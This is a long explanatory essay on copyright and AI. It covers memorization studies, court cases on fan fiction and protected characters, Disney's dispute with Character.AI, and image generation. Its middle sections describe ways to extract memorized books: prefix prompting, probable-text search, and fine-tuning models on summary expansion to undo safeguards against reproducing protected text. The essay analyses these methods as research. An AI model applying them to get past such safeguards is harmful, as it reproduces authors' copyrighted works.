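In 30 tries, the chance of getting the passage at least once is about 0.91 if its average is 0.95, and about 0.0004 if its average is 0.80. Any one user is unlikely to get the second passage, but if a million people each tried once from the same opening words, about 14 would be expected to get it. This matters mostly for famous texts, because few people start from the same paragraph of an obscure one.

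These formulas assume that the system picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. If it always takes the most likely token instead, a passage in which every token has a probability above one half, such as 0.80, would come out word for word every time. How easily a text can be extracted therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

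When a developer publishes a model's parameters, researchers can read these probabilities without collecting thousands of responses. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 14 such models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. All the books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers used for training. The team chose 100 at random and deliberately selected the other 100 to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who sued Meta.

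Researchers took 100 tokens from the start of a book, gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, which takes about 27,000 steps for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. A book's coverage is the share of its text in at least one extracted passage.

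To check whether one in a thousand was too low a threshold, the team ran the same procedure on books that Meta's Llama 3.1 models could not have memorized, because they were published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a chance of roughly one in 10 quadrillion of being reproduced.

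A second check used Microsoft's Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could reproduce text from only four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including lines that Coates quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. So extracting a passage from a model shows that the model memorized it, but not necessarily that the model trained on the book the researchers were testing.

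Most of the models had memorized almost nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of the two Llama 3.1 models in the study. On average, it had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, but it had memorized some books almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

The table below shows how much of the Harry Potter book and *Sandman Slim* each of three models could reproduce, counting only 50-token pieces that the model had at least a given probability of generating. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

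| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

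Larger models generally memorized more than small ones, and newer Llama models memorized more than older ones of similar size. Developers' choices also seem to matter. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, against 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. All three were trained on Books3, so having a book in the training data doesn't by itself determine how much of it a model retains.

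Prompt length can also change the result. In tests on Llama 3.1 70B, 50-token prompts extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, while 800-token prompts extracted nearly 80%. The figures in the table are therefore closer to a minimum than to a full count of what the models contain.

High coverage in 50-token pieces doesn't mean a model can recite a book from start to finish. Someone using this method to copy a novel would already need half of it to supply the prompts. To test something closer to recitation, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and searched for the most probable continuation. The model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, which scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

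The team calls this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books. The 14 models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers tested versions that only continue a text, without the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. The results show that a model can store a whole novel, but they don't give a memorization rate for the assistants people use now.

In later work, much the same team looked for near-verbatim text, which exact matching misses. They found that passages with an exact-match probability of only about 0.1% often come out nearly word for word on the first attempt when the system searches for the most probable text instead of choosing tokens at random. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that researchers have also obtained long passages of books from commercial assistants.

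This variation between books makes court cases harder for both sides. A developer can truthfully cite a low average even though the owner of *Harry Potter* can truthfully say that the model contains the book. Kadrey could not say the same about *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to these claims, because class members must share the same basic facts, and whether a model copied a book may differ even between two books by the same author.

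They also think responsibility for an infringing output should depend partly on how much effort it took to produce. If a simple prompt produces the text, the case against the developer is strong, but if a plaintiff's lawyer had to run a thousand prompts, some of the responsibility should arguably fall on the lawyer. This view is more graduated than either side's position in the lawsuit over Claude and song lyrics.

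### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues) made the much larger claim that commercial models hold large parts of many copyrighted books, and that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can undo the safeguards that normally keep this text from users. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books not used in the fine-tuning.

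The fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book by the team's measure, and some unbroken matches ran past 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books also reproduced text by more than 30 other writers. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored about 7% on average when given the same kind of summaries, and it never matched more than 26 words in a row.

The 85–90% figure measures something different from the coverage figures for Llama. Each model wrote 100 versions of every passage. After removing phrases that were already in the summary, the team counted any run of five or more words that appeared anywhere in the book, then pooled the matches from all versions into one score. A book can therefore score high even if the model never produced a full paragraph of it. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 43% on Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis*, but its longest unbroken match was 17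 words.

A. Feder Cooper, the computer scientist who led the study of open-weight models, published a detailed criticism of the paper in September 2026, after people involved in or considering copyright suits had asked about it. Cooper's first objection was that five-word matches are far too short. They can easily be coincidence, and adding up thousands of them doesn't make the total any more reliable.

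The second objection was that the prompts may leak the text. For example, a summary might read "Anna, worried about the storm, goes with her brother on a walk to the old lighthouse". A competent model could turn this into "Anna and her brother walked to the old lighthouse". If the book contains the same nine words, the method counts them as memorized. Removing shared phrases of five or more words doesn't prevent this, because the summary and the new sentence share only shorter ones.

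Cooper's third objection was that the team had not measured both problems by running the entire procedure on books published after the models were trained. Any coverage of those books would have to be false, since the models could not have memorized them. The team did fine-tune models on artificial stories as a comparison, but the result was not entirely reassuring. GPT-4o's score for Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from about 6% to 19% while its longest match stayed at 18 words, so the score can apparently triple without the model reproducing a longer passage.

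Cooper accepts that the long matches are evidence of memorization. A model can't assemble 200 consecutive words of a novel by luck or from a summary. Neither objection explains how GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on Murakami, produced 425 consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale*.

Liu and colleagues do not seem to have published a separate reply. The current version of their paper doesn't mention Cooper's criticism, but it includes three analyses that are relevant to the objections.

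The most useful analysis breaks the scores down by match length. In the tests on authors other than Murakami, the average score was about 49%, and 77% of the matched text came from runs of only five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more, which clear the usual minimum, made up 5.6% of the matched text. Multiplying 49% by 5.6% suggests that these long runs covered about 3% of an average book. The share was far higher for a few books. With GPT-4o, long runs covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

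A second analysis estimates how much of the score is chance. The team compared books with what the fine-tuned models had written from summaries of unrelated books. The average score was 11%, so coincidence alone can't account for averages of 35% and 49%. But the comparison is weak evidence about leaks, because a summary of one novel doesn't reveal the names and events of another. The 11% score also supports Cooper in one respect. It is higher than the 7% that ordinary GPT-4o scored on books it had been asked about, which suggests that fine-tuning produces more short matches whether or not the model has memorized the book.

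The third analysis tests whether summaries that share more with the original lead to longer matches, and finds almost no relationship. This is good evidence against leaks, but only for the longest match from each passage, which Cooper doesn't dispute. It doesn't show how many of the five-word matches came from the prompts.

The headline figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a typical book these models contain. There is strong evidence that they contain long stretches of some famous books, and the 50-word results for *Coraline* are remarkable even without the five-word matches. Testing the models on books published after they were trained would show how much of the remaining matched text is actually memorized.

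The two sides are furthest apart on market substitution. Liu and colleagues suggest that the output could "well substitute for the source works", and ask why anyone would respect a paywall if a model could deliver the text. They compare this with the Google Books lawsuit, where the judges accepted Google's scanning of whole books partly because the company kept the scans secure. They argue that if a model's safeguards are weak, the fourth fair use factor could weigh against its developer.

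Cooper responds that nobody could read what the experiment produced, because the matches are scattered through other text and may be out of order. A person would need the book both to write the summaries and to put the pieces together. Cooper also estimated that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 for each of the 81 books, which is more than a paperback costs.

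On present evidence, Cooper's argument is more convincing. An ordinary user also seems unlikely to fine-tune a model to avoid buying a novel. The finding matters more to companies that fine-tune a model to build a writing tool, because their customers may receive someone else's sentences without asking for them. About 40% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the summary described.

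Another result suggests that what an assistant reproduces is a poor guide to what its model has memorized. Liu and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The original version scored as high as 92%. After that training, the scores fell to 10–25%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them to 50–80%. These scores rely on the disputed five-word matches, but false matches are unlikely to explain such large changes in both directions. The instruction training seems to have made the model less likely to reproduce the text without removing what it had memorized.

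### Whether the model itself is a copy

If a model's parameters still contain protected text, the model itself might be an infringing copy. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions about this in November 2025.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Justice Joanna Smith held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". A week later, the Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorized lyrics inside a language model were copies.

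Differences in evidence may explain the disagreement as much as differences in law. In Munich, simple prompts had made the model output the lyrics. In London, the judge understood the model to have learned statistical patterns from the photographs without storing them. Liu and colleagues argue that she might have found infringement if the evidence had shown that the model retained copies.

The location of the copying matters because copyright is territorial. A British court generally can't rule on copies that a company made in a California data centre. But if the model itself contains copies, distributing it in Britain could bring infringing copies into the country, even if the training was lawful in the United States. An American fair use ruling might then not protect developers who offer the model worldwide.

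US courts have not decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized, though they have rejected the broader theory that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. The US Copyright Act defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed and "from which the work can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". A DVD clearly meets this definition, but it is unclear whether a model's numerical weights do if they produce a chapter in one try out of 13.

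The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's parameters to be a fixed copy, because the parameters are stored in a lasting form. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no case for this. They predict that judges will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. (Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented AI developers in several copyright suits, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.) They don't much like this outcome as policy and suggest changing the law, but they consider it the most likely result under the current statute.

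The extreme cases would be clear under the functional approach. Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it reproduced in full from a few opening words, but not a copy of *Sandman Slim*. *Beloved* is a harder case because the model reproduces little of it from short prompts and most of it from long ones. A judge would have to decide how much effort still counts as straightforward, and the 0.1% threshold can't be used to decide that, since researchers chose it to avoid false positives.

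If a model legally counts as a copy of the text it has memorized, publishing it could be expensive for its developer. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If the model is a copy of *Harry Potter*, each download could be an unlawful distribution of the novel unless fair use covers it, and a court could order the model destroyed. A company that keeps its model on its own servers doesn't distribute copies this way, although the model may contain just as much text. The team sees no good policy reason for the law to treat open models more harshly.

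A functional test would also tie a model's legal status to the current state of extraction research. Fine-tuning and better search methods have already extracted text that earlier tests missed. In principle, an unchanged model could become an infringing copy years after its release because somebody found an easier way to extract the text.

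## Fan fiction and role-play with protected characters

Most fan fiction copies no sentences from the original. Someone who asks an assistant for a new adventure with Katniss Everdeen wants a plot that Suzanne Collins never wrote, so how much of *The Hunger Games* the model has memorized matters less. But the story still uses Katniss, her world and some of her history. That use requires permission if Katniss is a protected character and the story is not a fair use.

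### When a character is protected

In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand concluded that the less an author develops a character, the less copyright protects it. He used *Twelfth Night* as his example. If the play were under copyright, a second writer might infringe by following Sir Toby Belch or Malvolio closely enough. Writing about a riotous knight who disturbs the household, or a vain steward who falls for his employer, would not infringe, because those are only ideas, which copyright does not protect.

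In 1954 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suggested a much stricter test. Dashiell Hammett had sold Warner Bros. the film rights to *The Maltese Falcon* and then used its detective, Sam Spade, in other stories. Warner objected and lost. The judges thought copyright might cover a character only if the character "constitutes the story being told", and they saw Spade as only a means of telling the story.

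The same court has since been more generous to characters that audiences can see. Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, and sold them for about $90,000 each. Judge Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Mark Towle*, held that the car was a protected character, and drew three requirements from earlier cases about comics, television and film:

1. The character generally has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
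2. It is recognizable as the same character whenever it appears. Its traits have to be consistent, but its appearance can change.
3. It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression, so a stock figure doesn't qualify.

The Batmobile changed shape over the decades, but it always looked like a bat, carried the latest weapons and helped Batman fight crime. James Bond likewise stays the same character whichever actor plays him. A masked magician in ordinary magician's clothes, who only performs tricks and reveals how they work, fails the third requirement. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied the test to "Eleanor", the name car thieves give various Ford Mustangs in a series of films, and decided it was closer to a prop than a character.

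Ikuta's first requirement fits novels badly, since a character who exists only in words has no physical form. Other courts mostly ask how distinctive the character is, and they don't require much. *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* (2014), in which the Seventh Circuit held that the early Sherlock Holmes was in the public domain, repeats an example from a dispute over a comic-book character. An author can't own "an unexpectedly knowledgeable old wino", but can own one with a particular name, face, fake title and way of talking. By that standard, Miss Marple probably qualified for protection in her first novel, and so would nearly any named lead in a popular book or film.

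An assistant therefore doesn't need to run a legal test on every request. It can assume that copyright covers the famous characters of recent works but not character types, such as the hard-drinking detective. Changing a famous character's name isn't enough to turn the character into a type. A story about an orphan with a lightning-shaped scar who attends a school for wizards is still about Harry Potter, even if the orphan has a different name.

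*Klinger* also shows how little of a character may remain protected once the early stories are in the public domain. Among other things, the late stories gave Holmes a fondness for dogs and Watson a second marriage. A new author could use everything from the early stories. The estate complained that early traits could not in practice be separated from late ones, and the judges answered that if nobody could tell them apart, the late stories had added nothing to protect. They also saw no copyright objection to a story that disparages a character whose copyright has expired. The last of Conan Doyle's Holmes stories entered the US public domain in 2023, so an American user can now use every trait he gave the character.

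### Fan fiction as infringement and as fair use

A new story about a protected character is usually a derivative work, so writing one without permission may infringe copyright even if the author gives it away. Fair use is the main defence in the United States. American courts have rarely applied it to ordinary, free fan fiction because owners rarely sue over it. Lawyers rely on disputes over two commercial novels and an unusually expensive fan film.

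In *Suntrust v. Houghton Mifflin* (2001), the trustee of Margaret Mitchell's estate sued to stop publication of Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone*, which retells *Gone with the Wind* from the point of view of Scarlett O'Hara's enslaved half-sister. Randall took Mitchell's characters, many of her scenes and much of the plot, thinly disguising the names. The appeals court in Atlanta lifted the ban on the book because it was probably a fair use. The judges treated it as a parody because it used Mitchell's material to attack Mitchell's picture of slavery, even though it isn't especially funny. They also doubted that it would replace the sequels the estate licensed. The parties later settled.

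In *Salinger v. Colting*, J. D. Salinger sued over a novel by the Swedish writer Fredrik Colting in which a 76-year-old Holden Caulfield, the narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye*, escapes from a nursing home. Colting's lawyers called the book a parody and a commentary on Salinger, who appears in it as a character. In 2009 Judge Deborah Batts didn't believe them, partly because Colting had earlier presented the book as a sequel, and she barred its sale in the United States. Salinger had no plans for a sequel, but she reasoned that an owner's right to authorize sequels includes the right not to have any. An appeals court told her to reconsider the ban under a different standard for injunctions, but agreed that Salinger would probably win on copyright.

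In the third dispute, *Paramount v. Axanar*, Alec Peters had raised more than $1 million from fans to make *Star Trek* films. He released a 21-minute short free online and planned a full-length feature. In January 2017 a federal judge in Los Angeles rejected his fair use defence, because he had tried hard to make the films faithful to *Star Trek* rather than to comment on it. Giving them away didn't help his defence much, since viewers might watch a free film in place of a paid one, and Peters stood to gain in other ways. The parties settled before a jury could decide whether the films infringed copyright.

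Randall sold her book and Peters gave his film away, yet only Randall's fair use defence succeeded. So commenting on the original seems to matter more than whether the new work is sold. This is a problem for most fan fiction, which people write out of affection for the original world and a wish for more of it, and *Warhol* made the problem worse. But a 2,000-word story about two minor characters falling in love is very different from a million-dollar film, and it is hard to name a product that it replaces.

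The Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit founded by fans in 2007, takes the most confident view, maintaining that non-commercial fan works are transformative and therefore fair use. It argues that they add new perspectives, rarely compete with the original and often lead people to buy it. Its site, Archive of Our Own, hosts well over ten million fan works and doesn't let users sell or advertise.

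Some authors strongly object to fan fiction. Anne Rice told her readers in 2000 that she did not allow fan fiction about her vampires, and FanFiction.Net, then the largest archive, removed it. George R. R. Martin, whose novels became the television series *Game of Thrones*, wrote in 2010 that his characters were like children to him and that he didn't want other people using them. He also warned that an author who tolerates infringement may lose the copyright. Trademark owners can lose their rights in a similar way, but copyright generally doesn't lapse because its owner tolerated some fan fiction.

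The legal argument of the Organization for Transformative Works is reasonable for short, free, inventive stories, though the organization presents as settled a question that no higher court has decided. Rice and Martin's strongest objection is about control over the characters they invented, more than money. Under fair use, authors can't veto a parody or a critical retelling, but their ordinary rights over sequels do protect their interest in that control, as Batts recognized.

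### Summaries and sequel outlines in the authors' case

Martin is also suing OpenAI in New York, along with John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and other authors. They complain, among other things, that ChatGPT produces detailed summaries of their novels and outlines for sequels. According to TechStory, Martin's lawyers asked it for a sequel to his novel *A Clash of Kings* with a different story from the real one. ChatGPT outlined a book called "A Dance with Shadows", which, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Is ChatGPT allowed under EU copyright law*, continued the storylines of Tyrion, Daenerys, Jon and others and added new factions and magic.

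On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein denied OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim about outputs. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that he applied the "more discerning observer" test, in which judges in New York compare only the protected parts of works that mix protected and unprotected material. Stein thought an observer could easily find a summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel because it conveyed the book's feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". According to Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming*, the summary covered events including Bran's fall from the tower, the betrayals in the capital and the hatching of the dragons.

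Judge Stein reached the same view of "A Dance with Shadows", which used Martin's setting, plot and characters. In a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), he described most of the other outputs as "significantly less detailed", and he didn't assess them one by one. He had earlier dismissed a similar claim about summaries of news articles because the summaries mostly repeated facts.

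Stein was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he considered only whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs. He did not rule that either output infringed copyright, and he expressly took no view on fair use. The law professor Matthew Sag still called the ruling an assault on the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*. If short plot summaries infringe unless fair use protects them, thousands of Wikipedia articles also need a fair use defense.

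Sag has a point, because the summary repeated the story without Martin's prose, as reference books do. But Stein relied heavily on the amount of detail, and an encyclopedia or a review would have a good fair use argument. An assistant can reasonably keep telling people what happens in a novel, but it should be more careful with a scene-by-scene retelling that someone could read instead of the book.

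The ruling matters more for fan fiction, because if an outline with a new plot can be substantially similar to *A Clash of Kings* by using the same characters and places, a finished story can be too. An assistant that writes such a story has to rely on fair use or, in the European Union, on the pastiche exception.

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from those anyone can read free online and have not hurt sales. On November 6, Stein allowed 56 outside briefs (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). By November 24, the parties had filed their final briefs, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

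### Disney and Character.AI

Role-play is fan fiction that the user and the assistant make up together, with the assistant speaking as the character. Character.AI built a business on role-play by letting users create chatbots, each with a name and a personality, for other users to talk to. By 2025 the chatbots included many Disney characters from Pixar films, *Star Wars* and Marvel.

Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025, which Axios obtained (*Scoop*, 2025). Disney alleged copyright and trademark infringement, but its main concern was harm to its brand. Two campaign groups had reported that Character.AI's chatbots engaged in sexual exploitation and emotional manipulation with accounts registered to children. Disney also complained that young people would believe that they were talking to its real characters and that Disney had approved the service, according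 to MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025).

Character.AI replied that users had made all the chatbots, that owners could decide how people interact with their characters, and that it had removed the chatbots Disney complained about. It also said it hoped to work with owners on official versions.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Disney agreed to open the bidding for some of Character.AI's assets in a deal dated the next day, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). By December 2 Disney had won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and certain claims Character.AI held, for $20 million. Another buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the platform itself for more than $32 million, as Character.AI announced in *Character.ai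 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court must still approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

The announcement doesn't license role-play with Disney characters. Disney is getting rights to Character.AI's property, but the platform's new owner isn't given any rights to Darth Vader. The dispute also hasn't produced a ruling on whether a chatbot that talks like the character infringes copyright.

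For a general assistant, playing Darth Vader in a private game is much like writing a private story about him. It can improvise new scenes in his manner without reciting the films' dialogue. If the user seems unsure, it should say plainly that it is an AI with no connection to Disney. A developer who wants to publish a Darth Vader chatbot for thousands of customers, however, should get a licence. A licence wouldn't make the sexual content in the report Disney cited acceptable, because it would be unacceptable with children whoever owned the character.

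### Three requests worked through

A parent asks for a 600-word bedtime story in which Elsa, from Disney's *Frozen*, helps their daughter stop being afraid of thunder. The assistant should write it. The plot is new, one family will read it, and parents have always made up such stories aloud. Its fair use defence is uncertain after *Warhol*, because Elsa is clearly a protected character and the story doesn't comment on *Frozen*. But refusing would disappoint a child, and the story is unlikely to replace a Disney product the family would have bought.

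Changing one fact at a time changes the answer:

- **Copied wording.** If the parent wants Elsa to sing "Let It Go", the assistant should have her sing something new. The strict rule for lyrics doesn't loosen because they appear inside a story.
- **Length.** A longer story with its own plot is still fine for private reading. Length matters more if the assistant is retelling the film, because each added scene brings the result closer to a novelization that Disney could license. There is no magic number of words, although the *Star Trek* studios did set limits for fan films in 2016, at 15 minutes for one film or 30 for a story in two parts.
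- **Sale.** If the parent plans to print the story and sell it at a craft fair, the assistant should suggest a different heroine. Hans Christian Andersen's "The Snow Queen", which loosely inspired *Frozen*, is in the public domain.
- **Confusion with official work.** The assistant shouldn't lay out the story as a Disney book with the company's name on the title page. That could raise trademark problems even if the story itself were fair use. A line saying that it is fan fiction helps with confusion but doesn't cure infringement.

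A user who has just finished chapter eleven of a novel published this year might ask an AI assistant to write chapter twelve, starting with the real first page and then taking the story somewhere new. The assistant should leave out the real page, because that part of the request is for exact text, which the user can read in the book. It should offer to write its own chapter from the user's account of the story so far.

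Asking an assistant to continue a story from a pasted first page is riskier than it looks, because researchers use the same kind of prompt to extract memorized text. OpenAI reports that the authors' expert relied almost entirely on passages from the books, with instructions to continue them word for word. After more than 5.3 million prompts to OpenAI's older models, the longest passage the expert got was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. A result that took so many prompts doesn't suggest that ordinary users will often get a chapter, but an assistant should still steer the plot away from the published one and check its response for memorized text. It doesn't need to repeat the pasted page, which the user already has.

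A user's ownership of a book supports discussing it with them, and even reworking a page they paste in. It is also the best argument for giving them the full text, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to supply pages from memory to everyone who says they own a copy.

The third user wants a 90,000-word sequel to *The Hunger Games* to sell as an e-book. The assistant should decline to write it and briefly explain that the user needs the copyright owner's permission. A sequel for sale, with the same heroine and no critical purpose, is very close to Colting's novel, and it would compete directly with sequels that Collins may write or license. The assistant should also decline if the user splits the book into thirty requests for 3,000 words each.

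A user who writes an unlicensed story about protected characters may also be unable to stop others from copying it. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a writer had prepared an unlicensed treatment for a *Rocky* film and later accused Sylvester Stallone of copying it. A federal judge in California held that the treatment was an infringing derivative work, so the writer had no copyright to enforce.

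An assistant shouldn't refuse only because the user plans to sell the work, since *The Wind Done Gone* was a commercial novel. If the user wants to retell the Hunger Games from the point of view of a Capitol seamstress to attack the original's treatment of violence as entertainment, the assistant can help and recommend a lawyer before publication. It can also help a writer who claims to have a licence. Nobody can verify the licence in a chat, but professional authors do write tie-in novels, and the assistant can ask what the licence covers before starting a whole manuscript.

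For most people who want to sell their fan fiction, it is simpler to turn the idea into an original book. E. L. James's *Fifty Shades of Grey* began as *Twilight* fan fiction, but it already had no vampires and its hero was a businessman, so James mainly had to change the characters' names before selling it. A story set in the world of *The Hunger Games* needs more than new names. An assistant can help by building a new world, history and cast around whatever the user liked about the premise.

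### Whether an assistant may do whatever a fan may

One appealing argument is that an assistant may write whatever a fan may write alone, which would settle most of these cases. If a fan may write a story about Elsa, the fan may also use a pen, a word processor or a friend's help, and by this reasoning an assistant is one more kind of help.

Much fan fiction survives because copyright owners tolerate it, but their tolerance doesn't give writers a right to produce it. Owners can tolerate hobbyists and still object when a company offers fan fiction to everyone. An AI assistant also differs from a word processor because it chooses the words itself and may include memorized text.

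The more serious objection is that, as with lyrics, requests that are harmless individually could do harm at scale. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models. If one in a thousand asked for one fan story each week, the models would produce a million stories a week, and in well under a year they would have produced more than Archive of Our Own holds.

In *Bartz*, a 2025 case in San Francisco, Judge Alsup likened the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected that analogy because an AI model, unlike a schoolchild, can let one person produce countless competing works with very little effort. Chhabria still ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had hardly any evidence of such harm.

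Evidence of market harm is still weak. The authors suing OpenAI allege that people can now generate books at "the press of a button", and OpenAI responds that the authors couldn't name a particular lost sale. On October 6, 2026, Judge Stein also barred the authors from relying on a study of market dilution, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). His order was a single paragraph, so it offers little basis for judging whether the study was right.

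OpenAI's main legal reply is that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition by new, non-infringing works. That argument works for an original fantasy novel, but less well for a story about Tyrion, which uses a character Martin owns and might replace a sequel he could license. The number of stories an AI can produce is therefore a stronger objection to fan fiction than to original stories. It matters less when each story has a single reader, because a popular fan novel posted online can reach more people than thousands of bedtime stories that nobody shares.

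The other objection is that fans write for free, while AI companies charge. The Organization for Transformative Works defends fan works largely on the ground that they are non-commercial. An AI company can't rely fully on that argument, just as the copy shop in *Princeton University Press* couldn't rely on its student customers' non-commercial purpose. How much this matters depends on what the company sells. Few people subscribe to a general assistant for its stories about Elsa, but a service that advertises conversations with her is selling the character.

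The comparison between an assistant and a human fan is good enough to justify short private stories and games. It doesn't justify a novel for sale or a public chatbot, because a fan would need permission for those too. The same distinction should probably decide how much an author's objection counts. Archive of Our Own hosts stories that the original authors dislike, and an assistant needn't refuse a private story about Anne Rice's vampires just because she disapproved of fan fiction. But a company that publishes a ready-made version of someone's character should ask first.

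## Drawing protected characters, covers and logos

People recognize Elsa by her braid, her ice-blue dress and the proportions of her face, all of which are protected expression. An assistant that draws her well has therefore copied her design, even if the scene is new. A bedtime story about her can leave out nearly everything Disney's animators drew. This makes pictures of protected characters harder to justify than stories about them, even when the user has the same harmless reason for asking.

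Changing a character's pose or colour makes little difference to whether a drawing infringes. The Batmobile remained a single protected character even though its shape changed over the decades. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) notes that a drawing of Nintendo's Mario dancing would also infringe. Giving Mario a green cap would mostly turn him into Luigi, another character Nintendo owns.

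An older version of a character may be free to use, as with Betty Boop. The Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) has been in the US public domain since January 2024. His white gloves, from 1929, became free a year later, but his redesigned face and eyes, from around 1939, are still under copyright. If a user asks for the 1928 Mickey, the assistant should check the image for these later features, because the generator was probably trained on far more pictures of the modern version.

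Covers of books, records and magazines usually contain someone's artwork, so redrawing one usually means copying a whole picture. Copyright doesn't protect the title or the author's name, so an assistant can put both on a new cover for a pupil's report on *The Hobbit*, with a dragon and mountain of its own design. Copyright also doesn't protect the idea of four people on a zebra crossing, but a close copy of the *Abbey Road* photograph, with the same street, clothes and camera angle, takes the photographer's expression.

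### What trademark law adds for logos

Trademark law protects the names, logos and other signs that buyers use to identify who made a product. Unlike a copyright, a trademark lasts as long as its owner keeps using it. Trademark infringement depends mainly on whether buyers are likely to be confused, rather than on whether someone copied.

A company name in plain lettering is usually too simple for copyright, though it may be a valuable trademark. How the user plans to use a logo therefore matters more than how closely the assistant draws it. The Apple logo on a slide comparing phone makers is unlikely to confuse anyone, but the same logo on the packaging of an unofficial charger could mislead buyers. US law also protects famous marks against some uses that weaken or tarnish them, even if nobody is confused.

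Characters can be trademarks too. A T-shirt maker can print the 1928 Mickey but can't suggest that Disney made the shirt. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court warned against using trademark law to prolong an expired copyright. So an assistant doesn't need to refuse a public-domain character just because a company still uses it as a brand.

An image generator can also add a trademark that nobody requested. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty Images watermarks on new pictures, and a London court upheld a small part of Getty's trademark claim because of this.

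### How a generator draws a character nobody named

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over about 50 steps. The user's words steer each step towards pictures that had similar captions. If most captioned pictures of a video-game plumber show Mario, the model will probably draw Mario when a user asks for a video-game plumber.

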